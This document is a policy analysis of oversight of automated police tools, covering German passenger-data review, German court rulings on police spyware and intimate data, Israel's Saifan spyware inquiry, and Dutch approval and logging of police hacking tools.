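A human check is useful only if the reviewers notice mistakes. The German figures are the most recent evidence from passenger screening. They are counts of cases, and one case can include several matches for the same passenger and flight.

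| Germany | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers, counting frequent flyers each time | 153.7 million | 176.9 million |
| Cases from databases | 207,409 | 242,427 |
| Cases from preset criteria | 6,831 | 4,615 |
| Cases passed on after review | 89,982 | 100,406 |
| Share of cases that reviewers rejected | 58% | 59% |

These reviewers do not approve everything, and their workload looks manageable. The unit had 100 posts in 2026, so if everyone reviewed matches, each would handle about 2,500 cases a year, or roughly 11 per working day. The real number per reviewer must be higher, because the unit also answers thousands of requests for old records.

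But a high rejection rate doesn't prove that staff rejected the right cases. In 2025, officers found the wanted passenger and took action 12,819 times, including 1,556 arrests. Another 76,204 referrals came from alerts for objects, and the government has no figures on their outcomes. The published figures also don't show how many wanted people the reviewers wrongly let go. The European Commission's account of manual review covers IT design and internal procedures but includes no test of the reviewers' accuracy.

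Small lapses in review matter because false matches are common. Suppose 1,000 of the 5,900 people flagged per million passengers deserve further attention. A reviewer who referred all 1,000 and caught 95% of the 4,900 false matches would still refer 245 people by mistake, about one in five of her referrals.

Reviewers probably do best when they have information the program lacked or did not use. If a passenger merely shares a name with a fugitive, a date of birth may show whether they are the same person. A match with preset criteria gives the reviewer less information, since she may have only the same odd route and cash payment that the software used. Such cases made up less than 2% of the German total in 2025, and the government did not report separately how many passed review. According to the Bundestag answer, the unit was running 83 sets of criteria in October 2025, the oldest since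 December 2021.

Limited research on other systems supports this distinction. Adensamer and Klausner cite a case study of an American child welfare hotline where a risk-scoring program sometimes displayed wrong scores. Trained staff could detect errors and respond sensibly, and they had the caller's account to compare with the score. Fingerprint matching is less encouraging. Among a million prints, some pairs are so alike that neither software nor an expert can tell them apart. A program that searches a huge database for the most similar print tends to find those pairs, so experts are least able to catch errors where the program is most likely to make them.

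Working conditions also affect how people check matches. Researchers who observed police using facial recognition in London and South Wales found that the officers' expectations, their boredom and the position of the camera all affected the results. Adensamer and Klausner add that managers often expect staff to work faster once software makes suggestions, yet still hold them responsible for decisions they lack the training to question.

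More accurate software could make the reviewer's job harder. In a passenger unit most matches are wrong, so the staff expect mistakes. If a tool were right 99% of the time, a reviewer who approved everything would be too, and neither she nor her manager would easily notice that she had stopped checking. A police force could test for this by mixing known false matches into her queue and counting how many she approved.

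## Germany's police spyware and the protection of intimate data

Police spyware is software that police covertly install on a device to copy its data or monitor its use. Under German law, somebody has to recognise when a message or file is too intimate for the state to use, even if it would help to solve a crime. This is harder than the task of staff in a passenger data unit, who check whether software has flagged the right person.

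German police have two powers to use spyware. Under the first, source interception, the software copies calls and messages on the device itself, before the sender's app encrypts them or after the recipient's app decrypts them. Police wanted this power because an ordinary wiretap now yields mostly encrypted data. The second, the online search, lets police go through everything stored on a device and watch everything the user does with it. Both require police to hack into the device, and after that only the design of the software prevents a source interception from becoming an online search.

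### A new right in 2008

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 27 February 2008* struck down a law that let the domestic intelligence office of North Rhine-Westphalia, a state in western Germany, search computers remotely. The law was the first in Germany to explicitly authorise such searches. The challengers were a journalist, a member of the left-wing party Die Linke and three people who worked at a law firm.

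The Court found that existing rights left a gap. The privacy of telecommunications protects a message in transit, but not the copy that stays on the phone afterwards. The inviolability of the home protects a place, but spyware works wherever the laptop is. The Court thought the right to control one's personal data was too weak to protect against an intrusion that can yield enough material at once to build a profile of someone's personality.

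To fill the gap, the Court recognised a right to the confidentiality and integrity of information technology systems. The right covers devices that can hold enough varied personal data to reveal essential parts of a person's life, such as home computers and the more versatile mobile phones. Breaking into a device violates its integrity, and so infringes the right, even before the software copies anything, because whoever controls the device can spy on it or alter it. Experts told the Court that the software might damage data by accident, and that the authorities or outsiders could use it to delete, change or create files.

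The state may limit this right by infiltrating a computer to prevent harm if specific facts point to a danger to somebody's life, body or freedom, or to public interests on which the existence of the state or human survival depends. It normally needs a judge's order. The Court set the same threshold for police and intelligence agencies because a search affects the person equally whichever of them carries it out.

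The Court was more lenient toward source interception. If technical and legal safeguards strictly confined the software to ongoing communications, the Court would apply only the older right to private telecommunications.

### Avoid first, delete afterwards

The core area of private life, which the Court derives from human dignity, includes feelings, reflections, highly personal experiences and confidential conversations with the people one trusts most. Its protection is absolute, so no judge may weigh it against the seriousness of a crime.

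The 2008 judgment requires two stages of protection. First, the law must ensure that the authorities avoid collecting core data as far as technology and investigative methods allow. Second, because spyware usually copies data before anyone can tell what they contain, somebody must examine the copied data and delete any core data without delay. Nobody may use or share the core data.

The Court relied mainly on the second stage because all the experts it heard said that filtering software was too unreliable to protect the core area. The Federal Constitutional Court (2016) took the same view in a later case and wrote that spyware offers only full access or none. But it also held that if technical means can identify and isolate highly confidential information, the authorities may not access it at all. The experts gave their opinion before language models existed. If software can now recognise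 at least some intimate messages reliably, police arguably have a duty to filter them out on the device, although no legislature has changed the rule.

An American warrant requires a filter to decide whether an item is responsive. In Germany, somebody must also decide whether the item is intimate, and if it is, it must be excluded even if it is responsive.

### A diary, a marriage and an alibi

Suppose police spyware copies a diary. In one entry the writer rages at a former employer, imagines the office burning and wishes everybody in it dead. The next entry reads "Side door, 7.40, Friday. Bring the blue bag." Planning a crime falls outside the core area of private life, so police may use the second entry once they recognise it as a plan. The first probably stays protected. Under the 2016 judgment, notes that reveal only inner feelings, with no indication of a specific crime, keep their protection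 even if they might explain a motive. A list of violent keywords would get both entries wrong, because only the first contains any.

The Court generally presumes that confidential talk between partners belongs to the core area, even if they also chat about the shopping. This presumption doesn't hold for talk that directly concerns a specific crime. If a woman writes to her husband that she has buried stolen money behind the garage, police may use the message even if she also writes about their marriage. They may not use what she tells her psychotherapist about the theft in confidence. The Court puts therapy, religious confession and talks with a defence lawyer in the core area because these situations encourage people to admit wrongdoing.

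Software could apply part of this rule with a list of lawyers' and therapists' phone numbers. But the people one trusts most can include close friends, who aren't listed in any directory. It is also unclear how much text one incriminating line exposes. If the couple's chat thread goes back six years, the line about the money might expose that message, the evening's conversation or the whole thread. The Court says that "communication that directly concerns criminal conduct" is unprotected but doesn't define where a communication begins and ends, so whoever configures the filter has to decide. Motive also matters, because under the 2008 judgment police need not hold back if specific signs suggest that people are deliberately mixing intimate and criminal content to evade surveillance.

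The alibi is the most uncomfortable of these examples. A man suspected of arson may have spent the night of the fire in a psychiatric ward and have the discharge letter on his phone. A program searching for relevant evidence should rank that letter first. Doctors can be among the people one trusts most, so the letter may well belong to the core area. If it does, the state may not use it "in any way", even as a lead for further investigation, and must delete its copy.

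The man still has the original and can show it to the police. But the search is covert, so he may not know that anybody suspects him. A rule meant to protect him from the state could then leave him under suspicion for longer. Letting him waive the protection once he knows would make sense, though the Court's general statement of the ban mentions no such exception. If a program deleted intimate data automatically, nobody in the police would know that an alibi existed.

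To write these rules into search software, a programmer would first have to settle questions that the judges left open.

### The program the hackers took apart

The limit on source interception should be easier to enforce in software, because a developer can build a program that handles only calls. The Court had said in 2008 that technical safeguards must enforce the limit. In October 2011 the Chaos Computer Club, a large German hackers' association, published its analysis of a program that police had used for source interception. The club had received copies of the program from an anonymous sender.

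The Chaos Computer Club (2011) found that the program could do much more than intercept internet calls. It could take screenshots of the browser window, which might show an unsent draft email. Its operators could also load and run other software, including software to turn on the microphone or camera. An order to intercept communications does not permit police to search a computer or bug a room. The club also found the program's security so poor that strangers could have taken over an infected computer or sent the police false data.

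According to the club, the developers "never even tried to put in technical safeguards" that would limit the program to phone calls. Officials had told the club in 2008 they would tailor each copy to its case and put the software through exceptionally strict quality control. Yet all the versions the club received used the same encryption key.

EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reported in *German police accused of using a Trojan backdoor for interceptions* that officials said they would examine the claims. Wolfgang Bosbach, who chaired the German parliament's internal affairs committee, said it would be "a very grave incident" and clearly illegal if the allegation was accurate. The Free Democratic Party wanted an investigation, and a ban on the software until the matter was clear. Schneier (2011) noted in *Official Malware from the German Police* that the justice minister also called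 for an investigation.

The authorities responsible for the software also defended it and claimed that nobody could tamper with its logs. On 26 October the Chaos Computer Club (2011) replied with an analysis of a newer version. The club reported that operators could still load any code they liked and that the logs could be manipulated.

The club's evidence concerned what the program could do, and did not show that an officer had switched on a microphone or planted a file. But if somebody can rewrite the logs, nobody can use them to clear the police either. Carnivore's operators, who had no audit trail, had been in much the same position. One badly built tool can't prove the club's broader claim that interception can't be separated from a full search, but it does show that the Court's condition meant little while nobody outside the authorities checked the code. The Netherlands has tried to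 address this problem by having police hacking tools approved.

### Who may read the data first

In 2016 the Court reviewed the counter-terrorism powers of the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA). It accepted online searches in principle but found the protection of the core area inadequate. It held that an independent body must screen the data and remove intimate material before the BKA can learn of it or use it.

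The existing law had left most of the screening to the BKA's own staff. One of them, the data protection officer, did not take instructions from superiors, and the court that ordered the search had general oversight. This did not satisfy the Constitutional Court, which wanted outsiders with no security duties to do the screening and make the decisions. A BKA employee bound to secrecy may explain the investigation to them, and the office may help with technology and translation.

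An outside screener has less reason to hand everything over than the specialist in the American baseball case did, as long as the police can't open the data while they wait.

The Court required different levels of independent screening for different types of surveillance. If police bug a home, the independent body must receive every recording. For telephone and internet interception, the legislature may limit independent screening to doubtful cases. Online searches fall in between. The Court considered them about as severe as bugging a home, but thought that the contents of a computer, taken as a whole, are typically less private than what people say and do at home. The Court did not go as far as the Chaos Computer Club, which had argued in 2011 that police who take data from a laptop are taking them directly from the core area.

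Two judges dissented from parts of the judgment. One of them, Justice Michael Eichberger, objected that the majority was dictating too many details to parliament, but he agreed that the security authority should not do the filtering itself when surveillance typically reaches into the core area.

Independent screening takes a lot of work. If a phone holds 200,000 items and a screener spends 30 seconds on each, one person working 40 hours a week would need about 42 weeks. A program could sort the items first and send the screener only those that might be intimate. Suppose 2,000 items really are intimate, and the program flags 99% of them along with 10% of everything else. The screener would have 21,780 items to read, which would take between four and five weeks. The 20 intimate items the program missed would go to the police unscreened.

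The Court accepts that the authorities can't prevent every accidental intrusion, but it doesn't say how many a filter may let through. A more cautious setting would reduce the 20, but it would lengthen the queue and hold back more of the ordinary evidence until the screener got to it. That delay matters if the police are trying to stop an attack, though the Court does let the legislature provide for quick action in emergencies.

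The authorities must delete the intimate data and document each deletion so that others can review it. The Court found that the BKA could destroy these records too soon. The BKA must keep them until the person affected has learned of the search and the data protection commissioner has made the next regular inspection. These inspections must be no more than about two years apart.

### The rules for criminal investigations

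The BKA's powers were meant to prevent terrorist attacks. Since 24 August 2017, the Code of Criminal Procedure has also had specific rules for using spyware to investigate crimes. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Teilweise Verfassungswidrigkeit der strafprozessualen Ermächtigungen zur Quellen-Telekommunikationsüberwachung und zur Online-Durchsuchung* (2025) describes these rules at length and strikes down part of them.

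| | Source interception | Online search |
|---|---|---|
| What police may collect | Ongoing communications, and stored ones that they could have intercepted in transit since the order | All data on the device and all use of it |
| Suspected crime | One on a list of serious crimes | One on a list of especially serious crimes |
| Who authorises it | A judge | A special chamber of a regional court |
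| Length of the order | Up to three months, renewable | Up to one month, renewable, but only by a higher court after six months in total |

The stored messages are in the first column because police may need time to install the software on a phone after a judge signs the order. They are allowed to collect messages the suspect sent or received during that time, but not older ones. The software can apply this bright-line limit by checking the date of each message.

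Some of the rules seem to respond to the events of 2011. For source interception, the police must ensure by technical means that the software can collect only the permitted communications. With either power, they may make only the changes to the device that the collection requires, and the software must undo them automatically at the end if possible. They must also protect the tool against unauthorised use. Each time they use it, they must log the tool, the time, the device and any lasting changes to it, enough detail to establish what data they collected, and the unit responsible. The code explicitly requires protection against tampering for the copied data but not for the logs, which the club had said somebody could manipulate.

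The rules on the core area are weaker than they look. Police may not start an interception or search if the facts suggest that it would yield *only* core data, which will almost never be true of a phone. In an online search, they must use technical means to prevent the collection of core data "as far as possible", so the protection depends heavily on the quality of the available filter.

If the software collects core data, the authorities must delete them immediately, or the prosecutor must submit them to the court that ordered the search, whose decision on whether anyone may use them is binding. Submitting the data could help the man with the hospital letter, since a judge would at least see his alibi before anybody deleted it. But the code does not expressly require all the data to go to an independent body first, as the Court had required for the BKA's online searches a year earlier. A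 prosecutor can submit an item only after somebody has recognised it as intimate, and that person may well be an investigator who has read it.

### Spyware and everyday crime

The Court decided two spyware cases on 24 June 2025. One concerned the police law of North Rhine-Westphalia. In the other, known as "Trojaner II", a group that included a defence lawyer and an investigative journalist challenged the 2017 rules.

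By then the limit to "ongoing communications" allowed far more than it once had. The program that the Chaos Computer Club examined was supposed to intercept internet calls. According to the 2025 decision, the provider in an ordinary wiretap hands over all data sent to and from a device. This includes all internet traffic, not just messages between people, but most of it is encrypted and police can't read it. Source interception covers the same data in readable form. A tool could therefore stay within the limit and still collect a detailed record of someone's life, because people now do so much over the internet.

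The Federal Constitutional Court therefore dropped the easier treatment it had given source interception in 2008. It now regards source interception as a very serious interference with both the privacy of telecommunications and the right to the confidentiality and integrity of IT systems. Police may use it only for especially serious crimes, and the Court struck down the part of the 2017 rules that allowed it for crimes with a maximum sentence of three years or less. A crime with a maximum above five years always qualifies. One with a maximum of five years can qualify if the legislature has good grounds to treat it as especially serious, given what the law protects and how people commit the crime. These limits refer to the maximum sentence in the statute, not the sentence a suspect eventually receives, although AFP's *Germany's top court limits use of police spy software* (2025) described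 the limit as jail sentences of more than three years.

The Court found less fault with the online search, even though it is more intrusive. It considered the search proportionate because the law already restricted it to crimes with a maximum sentence above five years. Its only objection was formal. The German constitution requires a law to name each fundamental right it restricts, and this one did not name the privacy of telecommunications. The rule stays in force until parliament replaces it.

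The Court also rejected the complainants' argument about intimate data, holding that the legislature did not have to make police break off an online search when the software picks up material from the core area of private life. Officers bugging a room must stop recording once they realise that they are listening to something highly confidential, but spyware that copies a whole device may already have copied a diary before anyone could order it to stop.

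## Israel's police spyware: functions the wiretap orders did not cover

Israeli police can get an order to intercept a phone's messages, but unlike German police, they must search the phone itself openly. From 2016 they nevertheless infected phones with commercial spyware that could also fetch stored data. They relied on an internal rule to stop staff from using data that the law did not let them take.

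### The newspaper's list

On 18 January 2022 the business daily Calcalist reported that Israel's police had been hacking phones without court orders, using Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group. According to Lawfare's *Stay Calm and Proceed With Caution*, the alleged targets included organisers of demonstrations against Benjamin Netanyahu's government. The police denied the story, but Attorney General Avichai Mandelblit soon learned that the software collected more information than they had first told him. On 31 January he suspended its use and appointed a team to investigate, led by Amit Merari, a deputy attorney general. The other members, Eyal Dagan and Tsafrir Katz, had run divisions of the Shin Bet, the domestic security service.

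A week later Calcalist published the names of people whose phones it said the police had hacked. BICOM, a British group that publishes briefings on Israel, put the number at up to 26, including former heads of ministries and associates of Netanyahu. The Israeli Justice Ministry's *Findings of the Inquiry Team on Wiretaps* (2022) reported that police had tried to infect the phones of two people on the list, both under court orders, and had succeeded once. The team found no sign that police had targeted anyone else on the list. Calcalist then retracted some of its more sensational claims.

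### Checking every infection

The police used a version of Pegasus that they called Saifan. In *Report of the Team for Examining Wiretaps of Communication Between Computers*, Merari, Dagan and Katz (2022) describe checking every phone the police had infected with it between 2016 and 2021.

Saifan kept an internal audit log on servers at police premises, but only NSO had the credentials to open it. Police users could delete records from their own screens but, according to NSO, could not delete or alter anything in the log. NSO staff extracted the time and phone number of each successful infection, and of failed attempts where the data allowed. For each one, the team then looked for a court order that covered the number on that date and permitted intercepting computer communications.

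The team found four exceptions, all of them failed attempts. In two, the order allowed only a different kind of wiretap. In the third, the order had just expired, and in the fourth, the team could not find the internal approval that police needed to add another number. The police called these honest mistakes. The team concluded that there was no basis for the claim that police had, without a court order, infected the phones of people they did not suspect.

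This is strong evidence about whom the police infected with Saifan, and no earlier police tool in these cases left a record that allowed such a check. But the team had only NSO's word that the log was complete. Police who can't open their own log depend on their supplier to show that they did nothing wrong. Suppliers may also see more than the log. Polish prosecutors say that Pegasus's maker had access to the data Poland harvested with it, according to Notes from Poland's *Israeli producer had access to data harvested by Poland using Pegasus spyware* (2026).

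### What came in besides messages

Israel's wiretap law dates from 1979, and parliament extended it to communications between computers in 1995. An order lets police collect what a device sends and receives from the date of the order until it expires, up to three months later. Saifan, the police spyware, also collected data that such an order does not cover.

| Data | Did the wiretap law allow it? | What Saifan did |
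|---|---|---|
| Communications after installation, while the order ran | Yes | Collected them by default |
| Data already stored at installation | No | Fetched them if an operator asked, with no way to set a start date until April 2020 |
| New contacts, notes and calendar entries | No | Collected them until April 2020, and after that unless operators used a new setting |
| List of installed apps | Only for an automatic security check that nobody sees | Showed the list to operators and analysts |

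Saifan sometimes stopped working while an order was still in force, so the police had to infect the phone again and requested stored data to fill the gap. In the team's example, police have an order for January and February and infect a phone on 1 January. The software fails the next day, and they regain access on 10 January. Operators would then use it to fetch the data they had missed. Until April 2020 they couldn't set a starting point, so the software also fetched older data of the same type, in many cases from before the judge had signed the order.

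In 2018 police lawyers approved gap-filling on three conditions. Operators could go back only as far as the first installation, they needed a second wiretap running at the same time, and they could not do it routinely. The software could not enforce the first condition, and the lawyers later told the team that nobody had informed them. Operators had been filling gaps since 2016, and they continued with or without a second wiretap. The attorney general's office has since concluded that the law doesn't allow gap-filling at all, even for days that the order covers.

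The police said they needed the list of apps to see whether any of them might expose the spyware. The operators never checked the list for this, because the software did so automatically. But on one visit to a police site, the team heard that the list might be useful for intelligence, for example by showing that a target used an app for trading bitcoin.

### Why nobody switched the functions off

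A company that sells spyware to many governments has good reason to include any function that one of them might want. A police force that lacks the legal power to use some of those functions then has to get them disabled.

The Israeli police knew this. Their lawyers discussed it in 2012, and police documents still mentioned the need for changes in 2015. Saifan went into use without those changes around the beginning of 2016, and the team could not find out who had decided that. The police cyber unit instead banned its analysts from extracting contacts, notes, calendar entries or anything older than the installation, and assumed this was enough to make the system lawful.

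In April 2020 the system gained a module called "warrant", where operators could enter the dates of the court order and choose the types of data to collect. But they could infect a phone without filling it in, and often did, partly because the module did not work properly for the first month or two. The team found that the system still collected contacts, notes and calendar entries from a significant share of the phones infected after 1 April 2020. Carnivore had the same weakness twenty years earlier, when it would run with the suspect's address left blank.

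Saifan sent contacts to the police because nobody had turned that function off. This was an error of configuration, and greater accuracy would not have prevented it, because Saifan had identified the contacts correctly. A tool that sorts messages by relevance makes a different kind of error, one of classification, when it wrongly labels a private message as evidence.

Configuration errors recur on every phone where the setting is wrong, but they are much easier to find and fix than a sorting tool's mistakes. The police could have put an old message and a calendar entry on a test phone, infected it with the spyware and checked whether it sent them back. Approving tools before use, as the Netherlands does, works well for this kind of fault. Once a developer removes the function, the error rate for that type of data falls to zero and the police lose no evidence they were entitled to, whereas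 making a sorting tool stricter usually loses some. The police therefore have less excuse for leaving a known configuration error in place for years.

The Chaos Computer Club found extra functions in German police spyware in 2011, but could show only what the program was able to do. The Israeli team established that the extra data had reached police computers. It considered this a breach of privacy whether or not anyone read the data, and wanted the police to disable the functions rather than forbid their staff to use them.

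### Did the police use the extra data?

The team checked 25 cases in which police had received prohibited data and an analyst had apparently opened it. The team found none of this data in the analysts' written tables or in the summaries they sent to investigators. State prosecutors checked another 23 cases with the same result.

These checks could have missed misuse of the data. If police had misused it in 6% of cases, a random sample of 48 would have about a one in twenty chance of including none of those cases. The prosecutors' cases were also not random, since they included some in which the defence had asked about the spyware. Analysts could also brief investigators orally, which would leave no record in the tables. The team reached no clear finding on how often analysts looked at prohibited data. The system sometimes displayed an item as soon as an analyst opened a target's page.

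A later audit, the State Comptroller's *Use of Technological Tools for Enforcement Purposes* (2026), was less favourable to the police. It examined police surveillance from 2011 to 2021, including thousands of installations on devices and millions of intercepted items. Ynet's *Police used nearly 13,000 wiretaps in three years without clear legal basis* reports what the Comptroller found about three types of intercepted data that officials had only partly regulated. In most of the cases he reviewed, police had handled the data in at least one prohibited way, such as exporting, viewing or using them.

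Ynet's *‘No Pegasus’* contrasts other findings from the audit with what police chiefs said in 2022. In January 2016, an official in the cyber unit listed about ten prohibited outputs and capabilities of one tool, but nobody disabled them. The comptroller also found 19 installations between 2019 and 2021 that were prohibited or of doubtful legality, including one on an innocent person's device through human error. He does not name the tools or cases, so these 19 can't be compared directly with the team's four failed attempts with Saifan. But his findings weaken the claim that an internal ban was enough to control what staff did.

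### The police's defence

The police said the team's final report, published in August 2022, confirmed that they had always acted under court orders (Globes, *Probe clears Israel Police of unlawful NSO spyware phone hacking*, 2022). This is nearly right about whom they targeted, but it does not address the finding about what they took. Roni Alsheikh, who was police commissioner when Saifan came into use, compared Pegasus to a Porsche and the police tool to a Kia. With the police tool, he said, "you only have the days during which the tap was authorized." He was describing the default setting and left out the command for stored data.

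A better defence is that the police did not want to exploit the surplus. The team accepted this after reading documents from before the purchase and interviewing the staff, who seemed to take the ban seriously. Encryption had also made such a tool necessary for the police, as it had in Germany. Good intentions matter in deciding whether to punish an officer, but people's calendars still ended up on police servers.

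It is also unclear how much the judges knew, and a court order is weak support for a function that nobody described to the judge. In the standard request form, police said they might have to install software and listed the kinds of data they planned to use, but they did not mention the prohibited data that would also come in. The team found no attempt to deceive the courts, although it had read only the forms, not the hearing records. It thought police should have told judges more. Police also requested every type of computer communication each time, and the team wanted them to justify each type separately. Ynet reports that until January 2022, even the prosecutors who asked courts to keep police methods confidential did not know everything the tools could do.

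### Would American law allow it?

*The Law of the Trojan Horse* (Haber, 2024) argues that Israel's wiretap law "was never meant to grant such broad access". A traditional wiretap picks up what people say while it is running. Spyware on a phone can also reach years of stored messages and linked accounts, and it can turn on the camera and microphone. Legislators writing rules for traditional wiretaps did not have to decide whether police should have these additional powers.

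Merari's team partly agreed and called for new legislation. But the attorney general's office held that existing law already allows police to infect a phone remotely. It relied on a section that lets police enter a place to install a listening device, and read "place" to include a phone. Lawfare calls this reading by far the most controversial part of the report. The reading comes with strict conditions, including the removal of every function that exceeds police powers.

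Haber thinks that American law on searches, stored communications and wiretaps could authorise the same practice, although nobody designed it to. As far as anyone knows, American police rarely use malware, and when they do, it is mostly to identify people on sites like Playpen. Police forces say they have looked at products like Pegasus and decided not to buy them, but Haber expects encryption to change their minds. He proposes an almost complete moratorium on police hacking of phones until legislators decide when to allow it, followed by strict oversight that relies partly on technology.

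Haber overstates Israeli police powers when he writes that police can "legally" gain access to more or less a suspect's whole past and present. Merari's team held that a covert search may not cover the past. In the United States, by contrast, police might be able to get a search warrant for the stored data along with a wiretap order for new messages. Some functions that exceeded an Israeli order could then be lawful there, and the suspect's protection would depend on how narrowly the judge had written the warrant.

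### Stalled bills

The team was willing to let the police use Saifan again once its surplus functions were removed and supervisors could easily produce reports from its log. A lawyer for the Association for Civil Rights in Israel told CTech, Calcalist's English-language site, that the group would consider going to the High Court if the police resumed using the spyware without explicit legislation.

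In January 2026 the police were still asking to get back the tools they had lost in 2022. They told Ynet that everything in the comptroller's audit had been lawful and that they had carried out all of the team's recommendations. The attorney general's office wants parliament to pass a law on police spyware, but a government bill stalled, mainly because ministers disagreed about whether police should be able to use spyware in corruption cases. A private bill by Tzvika Fogel, a member of parliament, had passed a ministerial committee more than a year earlier but had gone no further.

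## The Netherlands: approving and logging police hacking tools

Dutch law set safeguards before police began hacking in March 2019, whereas Israel's police put their spyware into use and relied on an internal ban to keep it lawful. A judge authorises each Dutch operation, technicians are supposed to test the software first, computers log what officers do, and inspectors publish a report every year. According to those reports, police have mostly used commercial software that nobody had approved.

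### Who checks what

Dutch law lets police secretly and remotely break into a suspect's phone or computer to investigate serious crimes. A public prosecutor writes the order, and an investigating judge must authorise it. The order names the device, the part of it that police may search, the categories of data, the purpose and the period. Police may tap messages and track the user. They may also copy data that were already stored, which Israeli police may not do.

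A national unit called the Digital Intrusion Team (DIGIT) does the hacking. It passes the results to the detectives on the case, who are not allowed to operate the software themselves.

Before DIGIT uses a "technical tool" (software that detects, records and transports data), an approval service should normally test it. The service checks whether the tool's data are reliable, complete and traceable, and whether outsiders could read or change them. The law first gave this work to TNO, a Dutch research organisation. A service separate from DIGIT but within the same national police force has since taken over. In 2022 only one employee could do the tests.

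A prosecutor can allow an unapproved tool if the investigation urgently requires it. The service should test the tool afterwards, unless the prosecutor decides that its nature rules out testing. Lawmakers expected this last exception to be rare.

The Inspectorate of Justice and Security (Inspectie JenV) supervises how police use the power, but it has no authority over the prosecutors who grant the exceptions.

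### Eight cases, then thirty-one

DIGIT used the hacking power in eight cases in 2019, under 17 orders, according to Inspectie JenV's *Verslag toezicht wettelijke hackbevoegdheid politie 2019*. Prosecutors ordered the use of a technical tool in six of the cases, and none of the tools had prior approval. Police submitted one for testing afterwards, and it failed. The inspectors found no sign that DIGIT had exceeded its orders. But the logs of officers' actions had gaps in all eight cases, so the inspectors could not establish whether anything had made the data unreliable. They made allowances because the team was new.

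The number of cases rose to 14 in 2020, 28 in 2021 and 31 in 2022, with some counted in more than one year. By the fourth report, Inspectie JenV's *Verslag toezicht wettelijke hackbevoegdheid politie 2022*, the inspectors had lost patience because many of their findings were the same as in the first three.

Police used commercial hacking software in 25 of the 31 cases in 2022, mainly on mobile phones. Of the 27 cases with an order for a technical tool, 25 involved an unapproved one according to the inspectors' detailed count, though their summary table has 26. Police submitted none of these tools for testing afterwards. In some cases, prosecutors had already decided that the commercial tool was inherently untestable. Inspectie JenV concluded that the exception had become standard practice for phones.

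The definition of a technical tool also made it possible to avoid approval. In two cases in 2022, DIGIT used software that met every part of the definition except sending the data automatically. An officer transferred the data by hand, so the prosecutor classed the operation as manual and no approval was necessary. DIGIT could not tell the inspectors why it had designed the transfer that way. The inspectors did not accuse anyone of evading the test, but the rule is too easy to avoid because it stops applying when someone transfers the data by hand.

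### What approval can test

The approval service tested three tools in 2022 and approved all three, and the inspectors could follow how it reached each result. But they could not confirm that DIGIT then used the approved tools. The service gives each approved tool a unique identifier. In one of the two cases with an approved tool, DIGIT had not verifiably recorded the identifier, and in the other the identifier did not match. A program could prevent this by calculating the tool's hash before each use and not starting if it differed from the approved tool's hash.

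The commercial tool posed a harder problem because the vendor kept secret how it worked. Inspectie JenV called it a "black box" for both police and inspectors. The vendor also managed the servers that police used to hack phones and could log in remotely, even during an operation. The contract required the vendor to get police permission each time, and DIGIT kept a list of the permissions it gave. But the police had no technical way to block the vendor or check what it did. They also could not rule out that a hacked phone was connecting to one of the vendor's own servers, or confirm that the software had fully removed itself afterwards.

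DIGIT itself tested the commercial tool on various phones in advance and, when a case came up, consulted the results for the most similar phone. By then the vendor had usually updated the software, and the suspect's phone might be set up differently. The inspectors accepted that identical conditions were a "utopia", but found that nobody had recorded what a failed test meant for a planned operation or who decided whether to go ahead.

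| Question | If testers have the code | If the vendor keeps it secret |
|---|---|---|
| Does the tool copy a planted message correctly? | They can check | They can check, for that version |
| Does it have hidden functions? | They can look for them | They see only what the functions they try do |
| Are police using the version that passed? | Yes, if the identifier matches | Often not, because the vendor keeps updating it |
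| Can outsiders reach the data? | They can examine the connections and servers | They depend partly on the vendor's word |
| Will the operator obey the court order? | A test can't tell | A test can't tell |

Testing a black box is still worthwhile. Regardless of who owns the code, testers could put an old message on a test phone and check whether the software collects it despite a later start date. This test would not reveal a function that the vendor can switch on later.

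Retesting a tool after every update would be slow, and police might lose access to phones while they waited. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, proposes that when American agencies use AI, a "material" change to a model should require new legal process. A similar rule for hacking tools could require full approval again when an update lets the tool collect a new type of data or send data somewhere new, and a short standard test for other updates. But police would have to know what had changed, and if the code is secret, they have only the vendor's description.

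### Thousands of hours of recordings

Dutch law requires continuous, automatic logs of officers' actions, access to the tool, the data collected and how the police systems function. In practice, DIGIT relied mainly on recordings of officers' screens and keystrokes. Some of these recordings were missing in early 2022, until a new recorder fixed the problem.

That left the inspectors with too much footage. DIGIT recorded thousands of hours in 2022 alone. If the total was 3,000 hours, one person watching for 40 hours a week would need 75 weeks. The recordings could help reconstruct a known incident but were of little use for finding an unknown one. The keystroke records had no timestamps, and nobody had verifiably recorded which version of a script ran when.

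DIGIT had many other logs, but it had mostly kept whatever its software produced by default. It had not defined what counted as an "irregularity", and police objected that the law didn't require them to. The inspectors had the better argument, since nobody can design a log to reveal irregularities without first deciding what they are. A rule such as "flag any file older than the start date in the order" would be far more useful than more video.

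DIGIT also kept a written journal. To protect police methods, prosecutors had told the team to write as little as possible in its official reports, which go into the case file, and as much as possible in the journal, which does not. In most cases in 2022, DIGIT stayed within its orders. When it may have exceeded them, it noticed in time, consulted the prosecutor, deleted the data and did not pass them to the detectives. But it did not always mention these incidents in an official report, so a defence lawyer might never learn of them. DIGIT had no set procedure for detecting such mistakes and relied on employees being alert.

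The rules require DIGIT to pass on only data relevant to the investigation, but it handed over everything it had collected, including any messages between suspects and their lawyers. Dutch wiretap systems are supposed to recognise lawyers' registered phone numbers and stop recording, but DIGIT had no such filter. When its staff came across privileged material by chance, they told the prosecutor at once. DIGIT kept its own copy on its systems because the prosecutor thought the duty to destroy it conflicted with a ban on altering recorded data.

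### How police and ministers replied

Police told the inspectors that lawmakers had regulated hacking in minute detail based on theory, and that some of the rules contradicted each other. They had no approved tool for phones, and the prosecutor had authorised the unapproved one they used. They also said they decided when the vendor got access. The inspectors replied that police gave the vendor permission, but the vendor had access all along.

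Neither the contradictions, though real, nor the undisputed police need for a way into encrypted phones excuses the poor logs. DIGIT repeatedly told the inspectors that it was short of staff and had put other work first.

Inspectie JenV then limited its work to record-keeping, security and internal controls until the minister decided whether to change the rules. Police drew up a plan for an internal control system in 2023, but the inspectors doubted that DIGIT had enough staff to build it, according to Security Management's *Hackbevoegdheid 2023 politie maakt opzet voor eigen controlesysteem*.

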